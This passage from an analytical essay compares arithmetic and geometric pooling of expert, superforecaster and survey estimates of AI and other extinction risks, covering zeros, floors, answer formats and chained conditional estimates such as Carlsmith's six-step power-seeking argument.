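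The ceiling explains only part of this lopsidedness. Even in log-odds, the 5th percentile for risk by 2100 is more than twice as far from the median as the 95th percentile (4.0 units versus 1.8).

The very low answers do reduce the geometric pool. In a lognormal distribution it would equal the median, but here the median is 2.4 times as high. The two ratios, 9.3 and 2.4, multiply to the overall ratio of about 22, so answers far above the median account for more of the gap than answers far below it.

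The eight highest answers account for at least 39% of the annual arithmetic pool, and the highest alone accounts for about 17%.

### Disagreement within the two groups

The difference between AI experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) accounts for little of the disagreement between the pooling rules, although discussion of the XPT usually focuses on it.

Pooling the two group medians, 0.38% and 3%, with equal weight gives an arithmetic pool of 1.69% and a geometric pool of 1.07%, a ratio of about 1.6. If every member gave their group's median, the ratio would stay below 1.7 whatever the relative sizes of the groups. The ratio for the individual answers for 2100 is at least 9, so most of the gap between the pools must come from disagreement within the groups.

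The public data show how large those disagreements are. Leaving out zeros, the superforecasters' answers alone cover about 11 orders of magnitude. Two AI experts gave answers far below the rest, and the others ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. (Grilo's 163 answers also include experts in other fields, so the AI experts' 3% doesn't represent everyone outside the superforecaster group.)

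Averaging the two group medians in the XPT's published summary discards the spread of the 169 people's answers within each group. The arithmetic average of the medians, 1.69%, is less than half the lowest possible arithmetic average of the individual answers. The geometric average of the medians, 1.07%, is more than twice the geometric average of the individual answers. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic average therefore raises the result by about 60% when applied to the medians, but by roughly a factor of ten when applied to the individual answers.

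The tournament offers little basis for choosing better forecasters and giving their estimates more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. In its other review of the results, the institute also finds no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

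### Nuclear war and natural causes

Grilo made the same calculations for extinction from nuclear war, from natural causes such as asteroids (excluding natural pathogens), and from any cause. The last column of the table adds the ratio the lognormal formula predicts from each spread.

| Cause of extinction | Arithmetic pool, per year | Median, per year | Geometric pool, per year | Arithmetic divided by geometric | 95th percentile divided by 5th | Lognormal prediction |
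|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 | 67,600 | about 300 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 22 | 489,000 | about 2,800 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.000937% | 22 | 5,760 | about 32 |
| Natural causes | 0.00840% | 0.0000641% | 0.0000469% | 179 | 66,500 | about 300 |

The ratio is 22 for both AI and nuclear war, even though the answers on AI are spread about 85 times as widely. The formula works reasonably well for nuclear war, where the answers are more symmetrical around the median and typical answers are lower. It fails for AI because so much of the extra spread comes from extremely small answers.

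The questions about natural causes and all causes combined have almost the same spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but the ratio is 179 for natural causes and 12 for all causes. The median for all causes is about 450 times as high, so outliers have much less room above it to pull up the arithmetic pool.

The estimates for natural causes are also the clearest evidence that the gap can arise even when experts and superforecasters agree. Karger told 80,000 Hours that experts gave 0.004% for extinction from natural causes by 2100 and that superforecasters gave almost the same figure. He suggests that agreement was easier here because the historical record provides a base rate for events such as asteroid impacts. Pooling the two medians would therefore give about 0.004% under either rule. But pooling the individual answers produces the largest ratio of the four.

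One person's answer accounts for much of that. It is the highest answer for natural causes and corresponds to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, which is very hard to reconcile with the geological record. It supplies about 70% of the annual arithmetic pool of all 150 nonzero answers. Without it, the arithmetic pool would fall from 0.00840% to about 0.0025% a year, the geometric pool would fall by only about 6%, and the ratio between them would drop from 179 to 57. Here the arithmetic pool's sensitivity to high answers looks like a defect, because the answer more likely reflects a misunderstanding or a careless entry than private knowledge of a natural threat.

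AI has no comparable base rate that would show that a high estimate is mistaken. A participant who says 92% may have seen something that others missed, or may be overconfident. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so the arithmetic pools for different dangers probably depend on some of the same people.

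The choice of rule can also change comparisons between risks. The estimate for AI is 14 times the one for natural causes under the arithmetic pool, 117 times under the geometric pool and about 200 times under the median. The arithmetic and geometric pools both put the estimate for AI at 5.8 times the one for nuclear war, so either would give a funder nearly the same ranking and proportions for those two risks, though their medians differ by a factor of ten.

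## Surveys of AI researchers under each rule

The tournament's 169 participants had four months to work on their answers. Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people but ask much less of each one. For the best-known survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. A typical respondent took about 16 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the results and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. The answers are now three years old, so they are better evidence about pooling than about what researchers think today. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists those results as coming soon.

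### Three wordings and a fourth question

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the stated cause or deadline. The means appear in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
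|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | none | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The headline figures of about 14% and 5% come from the last row, so they are based on only a quarter of the people who answered any version.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so nobody can consistently give extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave higher answers. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The 3.2-point gap between the means is probably more than sampling noise, and naming a specific mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

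The medians make the effect look larger than it was. Most people answer in round numbers, so when the median is near the edge of the 5% cluster, a small shift in answers can move it to 10%. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that put it above half and doubled the median.

AI Impacts combines the three versions of the question without averaging them. At least half the people in each random group answered 5% or more, and the second and third events are special cases of the first. So at least half of all respondents would presumably have given the first event a probability of 5% or more. This argument supports a lower limit on the median, but it can't give a mean or a geometric pool.

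Everyone also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome again had a median of 5%, but its mean was only 9%. One would expect higher answers than on the extinction questions, because this outcome covers more than extinction and disempowerment and the question assumes very capable AI. But having to make five numbers add up to 100% probably discouraged very high answers, lowering the arithmetic pool by almost half without changing the median.

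Whether opinion appears to have changed also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

Grace and colleagues use different rules for different questions. To forecast when AI will outperform humans at every task, they fit a probability curve to each researcher's answers and average the curves, which is an arithmetic pool. For extinction, they emphasize medians and the share of researchers whose estimates are above a threshold.

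### Why the mean is three times the median

In the published figures for the first version, half the respondents gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. Another 3% gave less than 10% and contribute at most 0.3 points. The remaining 47% must contribute at least 13.4 points, so their answers average at least 28%. The mean is three times the median because the upper half of the answers is spread over a wide range of high numbers, while the lower half lies between 0% and 5%.

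The survey's mean (16.2%), median (5%) and share giving at least 10% (47%) don't determine its geometric pool. Two invented groups of 100 people match all three figures. In both, 20 people say 5%, 17 say 10%, 11 say 20%, 5 say 30%, 7 say 50%, 4 say 80% and 3 say 90%. Of the other 33, 3 say zero, 20 say 1% and 10 say 2% in group A, while 13 say zero and 20 say 2% in group B. In each group, the 14 people at 50% or above account for 58% of the mean.

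A zero would make the geometric pool zero, so anyone computing it has to replace zeros with some small number, called a floor:

| Floor for zeros | Geometric pool, group A | Geometric pool, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 6.2% |
| One in a million | 6.0% | 2.6% |

The arithmetic pool is 2.2 to 6.2 times the geometric pool in these examples, compared with 9 to 17 times in the tournament. The survey's real ratio could fall outside the 2.2 to 6.2 range. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can compute the actual geometric pool after choosing a floor for answers of 0% and a matching ceiling for answers of 100%.

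The smaller ratio is plausible because people who type a percentage into a box rarely go below 1%. AI Impacts would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent, and correctly points out that this would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean. But it would greatly affect the geometric pool. If the 20 people at 1% in group A meant one in 100,000, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 16.0%, while the geometric pool (with a floor of 0.1%) would fall from 7.2% to 1.9%.

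### Who answered in 2023

AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received replies from 15% of the working ones. For most of the nonrespondents, there is no opinion on record to compare with the respondents' answers. Respondents' answers to the first version of the question averaged 16.2%. If nonrespondents would have averaged half that, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 9.3%.

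To keep opinions about risk from affecting who replied, the organizers offered $50, sent repeated reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who started, 95% finished. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply than average. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe, so correcting for the imbalance would raise the estimate slightly.

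People already alarmed about AI may have been more likely to take part. To check for this, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers don't explain the median, but they could still have raised the mean. Suppose one respondent in 20 took part only because they were alarmed, and answered 80%. Removing these respondents would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.8%, but the median would probably stay at 5% because so many people chose exactly that number. AI Impacts notes that the 45th percentile is also 5%.

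Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. It is unclear whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. An appendix table suggests a much stronger link. In it, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought least. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, because these two groups would account for nearly all of that 38%, leaving almost none among the other 970 people.

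An earlier survey, conducted in 2019, gives a rough idea of how much results vary between samples of the same profession. It asked 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences a similar question about long-run outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median was 2% for the slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% for the rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical work.

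A February 2026 survey covered leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work who were about to attend a summit. The 59 respondents who agreed to make their answers public estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Their mean estimate was 34.1% and their median was 25%. The organizers warn that the group probably leans toward people who already think these risks deserve dedicated work.

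*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher figures from the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered a question adapted from the first AI Impacts version. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% band.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This policy preference can't be converted into a probability, because someone might want a slowdown over a 2% risk of extinction or over job losses.

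The next table keeps the populations, events and deadlines apart. Its last column gives the pools that follow from the published summaries alone.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Mean | Median | Available from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | none | 16.2% | 5% | arithmetic pool and median |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | the same, through loss of control | none | 19.4% | 10% | arithmetic pool and median |
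| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | arithmetic pool and median |
| AI expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | none given | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | median only |
| AI expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | none given | 1% / 5% / 10% | median only |
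| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 34.1% | 25% | arithmetic pool, median and a narrow range for the geometric pool |
| Harvard event audience | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | none | 50.5% | 40–60% band | approximate arithmetic pool and median |
| AI researchers, reported November 2026 | none (views on slowing AI) | none | none | none | no pool |

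The safety leaders' summary is unusually detailed. Their answers run from 5% to 95%, so there are no zeros to replace, and the middle half lies between 14% and 50%. These figures, with the mean and median, put the geometric pool between roughly 27% and 35%. The limits come from dividing the group into quarters and arranging the answers within each quarter to make the pool as low or as high as possible, while keeping the overall mean at 34.1%. The choice of rule therefore makes little difference for this group.

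The answer format can greatly affect a survey's results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, by University College London, that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concludes from the replies that existential threat is not the field's main worry. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

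### Population or pooling rule

For the 2023 researchers, switching from the median to the mean multiplies the estimate by about three. Switching from researchers to safety leaders multiplies the mean by two and the median by five. Moving to the Harvard audience multiplies the mean by three and the median by about ten.

Population does not explain all of that difference. The safety leaders were asked about a different deadline and about every cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several other possible reasons for the gap with the researchers, including an added qualification in the question, answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Comparisons within the AI Impacts survey avoid these problems and show smaller differences. The median was twice as high for people educated in Asia as for North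 Americans and Europeans, and 1.8 times as high for people who had thought a lot about the subject as for people who had thought little about it.

The pooling rule seems to matter more than the mix of researchers surveyed, but whether to survey researchers, safety leaders or a self-selected audience matters at least as much as the rule. Researchers' estimates differ even more from those of the tournament's superforecasters, whose median for extinction alone was 0.38%.

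The rule also matters less in more worried groups, again because estimates cannot exceed 100%. The mean is 3.2 times the median for researchers, 1.4 times for safety leaders and about equal to it for the Harvard audience.

### Averaging survey headlines

It is tempting to collect figures like these and average them, as if each survey were one forecaster. Take the first group of researchers (mean 16.2%) and the safety leaders (mean 34.1%), and ignore for the moment that their questions differ. The average of the two means is 25.2%. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ respondents, however, the arithmetic pool of all the individual answers is

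$$p_A = \frac{n_1 p_{A,1} + n_2 p_{A,2}}{n_1 + n_2} = \frac{1321 \times 16.2\% + 59 \times 34.1\%}{1380} \approx 17.0\%$$

The simple average gives each safety leader as much weight as 22 researchers. That could be reasonable if safety leaders understand the problem far better, but then someone should argue for the weight openly. Weighting every respondent equally isn't neutral either, since the number of researchers depends mainly on how many addresses AI Impacts collected.

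Medians are worse, because the median of a merged group can't be calculated from the medians of its parts alone. The average of 5% and 25% is 15%, but if the 1,380 people formed one group, their median would be below 10%, since about 700 of the researchers gave less than 10%.

Applying the geometric pool to survey means hides how much the choice of rule matters. Means of 16.2% and 34.1% pool to 24.0% geometrically and 25.2% arithmetically, so the choice seems unimportant. But as with the tournament's group medians, most of the disagreement is within the groups, and the survey means have already averaged it away. A true geometric pool would need each group's average log-odds, weighted by group size.

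Another mistake is to count the same people more than once. The 16.2%, 19.4%, 14.4% and 9% means from AI Impacts all come from one survey, so they are not four separate estimates. Everyone who answered an extinction question had also answered the question behind the 9%.

Averaging the expert panel's estimates for 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, gives 6%, but this assumes that the two scenarios are equally likely and that nothing in between can happen. The panel's own unconditional median was 5%. The 23% that the panel's experts attached to the rapid scenario is the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will say in 2030 that it fits best, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. It is unsuitable as a weight because that share can differ from the scenario's probability. If 60% of experts were certain to choose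 another scenario, the forecast share could be no more than 40% even if rapid progress were very likely by some objective measure.

Even with correct weights, averaging the conditional medians generally doesn't give the unconditional median. Weights of 23% for rapid progress and 77% for slow progress give 0.29% by 2030 and 1.9% by 2050, close to the panel's actual medians of 0.3% and 2%, but they give 3.8% by 2100, compared with an actual median of 5%. The reliable method is to combine each expert's conditional answers using that expert's own weights, then pool across experts. The Forecasting Research Institute followed this order when it calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI. It computed the share for each respondent, then took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

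## Very small answers and zeros

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric pool 0%, even if 999 others answer 50%, because its odds are zero and multiplying by zero makes the whole product zero. Similarly, a single answer of 100% makes the pool 100%, because its odds are infinite. If a group contains both, the formula gives no result, because zero times infinity is undefined.

Grilo excluded seven zeros from the tournament's answers on AI extinction, six of which came from superforecasters. There were also ten zeros among 161 answers on nuclear war and nine among 159 on natural causes. How to handle these zeros is a matter of judgment.

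### Dropping, flooring, clipping or taking the median

People answer zero for different reasons. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and believes the risk is 0.3% may round down. Someone else may consider the event impossible. One tournament participant recalled a teammate who thought extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Others may just want to get past the question. Replacing a zero with 0.2% would be reasonable for the person who rounded, but it would badly misrepresent the person who meant "impossible".

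Dropping the zeros implicitly replaces them with another number. Removing a person from a geometric pool has the same effect as changing their answer to the pooled estimate of everyone else. The other 156 answers on AI pool to about 0.45%, so dropping the zeros treats seven people who saw no risk as if they had said 0.45%.

Another option is to set a floor, such as the 1% that Froolow used in a model of AI risk. Replacing only the zeros can put people in the wrong order. With a 1% floor, someone who said 0% would count as more worried than someone who said 0.2%. Raising all lower answers to the floor avoids this, but it changes the answers of people who chose a tiny number deliberately.

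Clipping, also called winsorizing, takes its limits from the answers themselves. A common version raises everything below the 5th percentile to the 5th percentile and lowers everything above the 95th to the 95th. If more than 5% of the answers are zero, the 5th percentile is also zero, so the zeros stay in the data. Clipping would therefore fail on the tournament's questions about nuclear war (6.2% zeros) and natural causes (5.7%). It works on the AI question (4.3%), but the lower limit depends on whether the analyst includes the zeros when calculating the percentile. If the zeros are included, the limit falls among the lowest few nonzero answers, the smallest of which is about 1 in 100 billion. If they are removed first, the limit is about 1 in a million.

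Clipping would also lower the highest AI estimate from 92% to about 37%, which by itself would reduce the arithmetic pool by about 0.35 percentage points.

Zeros don't have to be replaced with another number to take the median, because they count as the lowest answers. Including the seven zeros moves the middle of the tournament's list down by three or four places. But the median doesn't reflect how high the high answers are or how low the low ones are, so switching to it only to deal with a few zeros also discards a lot of other information.

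### How much the floor matters

Suppose a share $s$ of the answers sits on a floor $f$, and the other answers have average base-10 log-odds $L$. For small $f$ the odds are practically equal to $f$, so

$$\log_{10} o_G = (1-s)L + s\log_{10} f, \qquad o_G = 10^{(1-s)L}\, f^{\,s}$$

Lowering the floor from $f_1$ to $f_2$ multiplies the pooled odds by $(f_2/f_1)^s$. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore multiplies them by

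$$\left(\frac{10^{-12}}{10^{-6}}\right)^{s} = 10^{-6s}$$

The factor is 0.58 if 4% of the answers are at the floor, and 0.06 if 20% are. The next table applies the formula to the tournament and to an invented group with more zeros.

| Treatment of the zeros | Tournament (4.3% zeros, the rest pool to 0.45%) | Invented group (20% zeros, the rest pool to 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.45% | 1% |
| Replaced with 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
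| Replaced with one in a million | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| Replaced with one in a trillion | 0.17% | 0.010% |

For the tournament, how zeros are treated changes the geometric pool by a factor of up to 2.6, which is much less than the gap between the geometric and arithmetic pools. For the invented group, the factor is 100, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the analyst's choice of floor. The arithmetic pool is much less sensitive to zeros, and counting the tournament's zeros instead of dropping them lowers it by about 4%.

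### The same people, asked in two formats

Choosing a floor means guessing what small number a person would give if pressed. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that such numbers are extremely unstable. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, reports that they came largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

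The institute then gave the same pool of people a different form. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

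Changing the format moved even the median by almost six orders of magnitude. By comparison, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric pool divides the tournament's figure for AI by between 9 and 17. No pooling rule protects against a change of format, because it shifts most of the group's answers at once.

The second form changed two things, the scale and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A percentage box may suggest everyday numbers between 1 and 99, while "1-in-X" may remind people of lotteries. The examples could also have lowered the answers, since some were extremely unlikely events. Separating the two effects would take a survey with all four combinations of scale and examples.

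Some evidence suggests that the examples influenced the answers. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the institute removed the lowest example in a further round, several respondents chose the new lowest one. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, without having a particular magnitude in mind. If so, their answer of 1 in 15 million is a poor estimate of what they believe, but good evidence that they consider extinction very unlikely.

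This doesn't make the original 5% more trustworthy. Karger also recalled a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction and, when pressed, put the chance at about 15%. Some people apparently use a number like 15% to mean "unlikely", but an arithmetic pool would average it in as a literal 15% probability.

As of that interview, in September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. Both groups would probably shift less than the public, since many experts already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. But even a shift one thousandth as large would be a factor of 750, which would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.004%. The tournament's participants also had anchors, because its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four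 of which were 5%.

### Checking answers below 1%

One could try to settle which format is better by checking whether events given a probability of 0.1% happen about once in a thousand times, but this takes a great many questions. If a forecaster gives the same tiny probability to $n$ unrelated events and none happens, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only true rates above about $3/n$. Showing that events given 0.1% don't happen more often than that therefore takes about 3,000 questions, and for one in a million it takes about three million. The institute's review of short-run accuracy had 38 questions, and a perfect record on those would only rule out rates above 7.6%.

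Researchers can get around this by asking about risks that have known statistics the respondent hasn't seen. Karger demonstrated this by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure, which Karger gave as around 1 in 50,000. A single guess is weak evidence, though, and AI extinction, unlike bee stings, has no base rate.

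A larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, compares ways of asking for low and middling probabilities. Karger said answers from the first few hundred people suggested that some methods are more accurate than others, but he didn't know whether this would hold up. The institute has also planned tests of whether top forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict each other and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the true answer.

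Earlier psychology research gives reasons to expect errors in both directions. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate them once a question makes them think about the possibility. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) show that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they see an event as knowable in principle than when they see it as random. Two people with the same evidence about AI might therefore give very different numbers because one thinks the outcome can be worked out and the other thinks it depends on luck. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, discuss choices such as riding a motorcycle and raise the open question of whether people can even mentally represent the difference between two extremely small probabilities.

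*False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) argues that taking extreme precautions against a catastrophe requires an unstated judgment about how likely it is. The paper is responding to some people's conclusion that society should take such precautions without relying on probabilities. It also concedes that nobody knows how much superforecasting methods can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

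Even a forecaster who handles small numbers perfectly can't always believe a tiny calculated probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) explain why in *Probing the Improbable*. Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety argument can give a very low probability of disaster, but the argument may rest on a false theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the calculation. Write $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the argument being sound:

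$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The calculation gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a trillion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the risk if it is unsound is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds one in a million to the total risk. This is a million times the calculated figure, so the calculated figure hardly affects the total.

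| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 2 in a trillion |

The last row shows that when there is little reason to fear a disaster in the first place, the overall risk stays tiny even if the safety calculation has a fair chance of being wrong, because a mistake in the calculation doesn't make the disaster likely. This is important to note, as people sometimes treat the argument as proof that no risk can be tiny.

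For AI, the lowest nonzero answer in the tournament was about 1 in 100 billion. Suppose the person who gave it would say 1% if their main reason for confidence turned out to be wrong. Their original answer would then make sense only if they put the chance of that mistake at no more than one in a billion. Very few arguments about future technology justify that much confidence, and a forecast of exactly zero would require an argument that couldn't be wrong.

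This partly justifies a floor, as an estimate of how often people's arguments fail multiplied by the risk when they do. The same reasoning applies to tiny positive answers, so it supports raising every answer below the floor, not only the zeros. With a floor of one in a million, the tournament's geometric pool for AI would then lie between about 0.34% and 0.55%. Dropping the zeros, which is the crudest repair, gave 0.45%, so in this dataset its result is similar to that of the most defensible floor, partly by luck.

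Model error also undermines very high answers. If an estimate is 99.99% but there is a 5% chance that its argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%, the overall probability is 0.95 × 99.99% + 0.05 × 10%, or 95.5%. That is only 4.5 percentage points lower, but the odds fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 21 to 1, so the correction changes a geometric pool far more than an arithmetic one.

### Real knowledge and the incentive to be careful

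The best defense of tiny answers is that some are correct and well founded, like the 1 in 100 million for the lottery ticket in the earlier example. Tiny estimates of AI risk can also come from careful thought. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. A floor of one in a million would multiply his estimate by five for no reason specific to his argument. Still, anyone can check the lottery calculation, whereas the low estimates of AI risk depend on judgments about politics, technology and human resilience that nobody has been able to check in this way.

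A second reply is that scored forecasters have good reason not to give tiny probabilities carelessly. If the event occurs, the logarithmic penalty described earlier, using natural logarithms, is 4.6 for an answer of 1%, 27.6 for one in a trillion, and infinite for exactly zero.

These numbers overstate the incentive, because the penalty applies only if the event occurs. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.01%. Answering one in a trillion instead raises the expected penalty by about 0.0017, while answering 1% raises it by about 0.0095, more than five times as much. For an event this rare, then, the logarithmic score discourages a hundredfold overstatement more than an understatement by a factor of 100 million, and it strongly discourages only an answer of exactly zero.

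Forecasters lack even that incentive when they predict human extinction. The tournament paid participants to predict other people's answers, but Karger explains that the extinction forecasts in its main results came from a separate question with no reward for accuracy. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* recounts that some people on the forecasting platform Metaculus have joked about betting low on existential questions because nobody receives a score if everyone is dead. Forecasters risk neither money nor reputation by giving a very low answer to such a question, or a very high one if the deadline is 2100.

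### Careless low answers and careless high answers

The arithmetic pool has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to very high answers, as the 50% answer on extinction from natural causes showed. How the two weaknesses compare depends on how rare the event is. In the next table, 99 people agree and one person answers carelessly, either far too low or far too high.

| Answer of the other 99 | Careless answer | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
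|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | one in a trillion | 0.99 in a million | 0.87 in a million |
| One in a million | 50% | 0.5% | 1.15 in a million |
| 0.1% | one in a trillion | 0.099% | 0.081% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.60% | 0.107% |
| 10% | one in a trillion | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.4% | 10.2% |

If the other 99 are right that the risk is one in a million, a single answer of 50% makes the arithmetic pool about 5,000 times too high, while the careless low answer reduces the geometric pool by only 13%. If they are right that the risk is 0.1%, the 50% answer still makes the arithmetic pool six times too high. To reduce the geometric pool sixfold, the low answer would have to be about 78 orders of magnitude below the others. So for a rare event and a large group, one extreme answer can distort the arithmetic pool much more than the geometric pool, provided that someone has already dealt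 with the exact zeros.

Group size strongly affects how much one careless answer can move each pool. If four of five people say 0.1%, a careless fifth answer of 50% raises the arithmetic pool to about 10%, a factor of 100. A careless fifth answer of one in a trillion instead divides the geometric pool by about 63. The two methods' weaknesses are therefore fairly similar in a group this small.

A comment under Morris's post suggests that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they would, on reflection, mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about events that unlikely. This fits the public survey's first round, if many of those who said 5% only meant "very unlikely". If the comment is right, surveys that ask for percentages contain more answers that are too high than too low. But the same people could easily err in the other direction when shown a list of very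 rare events, and neither set of answers can be checked against a known probability of extinction.

For more likely events, the comparison in the table reverses. When the other 99 say 10%, the careless low answer lowers the geometric pool by about a fifth, while the careless high answer raises the arithmetic pool by only 4%. For a group of 100 and these two careless answers, the weaknesses are equally serious when everyone else says roughly 2%. That is close to the middle of the published medians for AI catastrophe, so someone who thinks the true risk is far below 2% has more reason to worry about careless high answers than low ones, and the reverse holds for someone who thinks it is far above 2%.

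## Multiplying before pooling or pooling before multiplying

Someone who splits a catastrophe into six steps and gives each step a 10% chance has put the catastrophe at one in a million without ever naming such a small probability. If several people estimate the same chain of steps, an analyst can either multiply each person's answers and pool the products, or pool the answers to each step and multiply the pooled answers. The order can change the result more than tenfold, even under the same pooling rule.

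### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known chain of this kind. It ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070, caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each estimate after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The table also gives the medians from a later review by superforecasters.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
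|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
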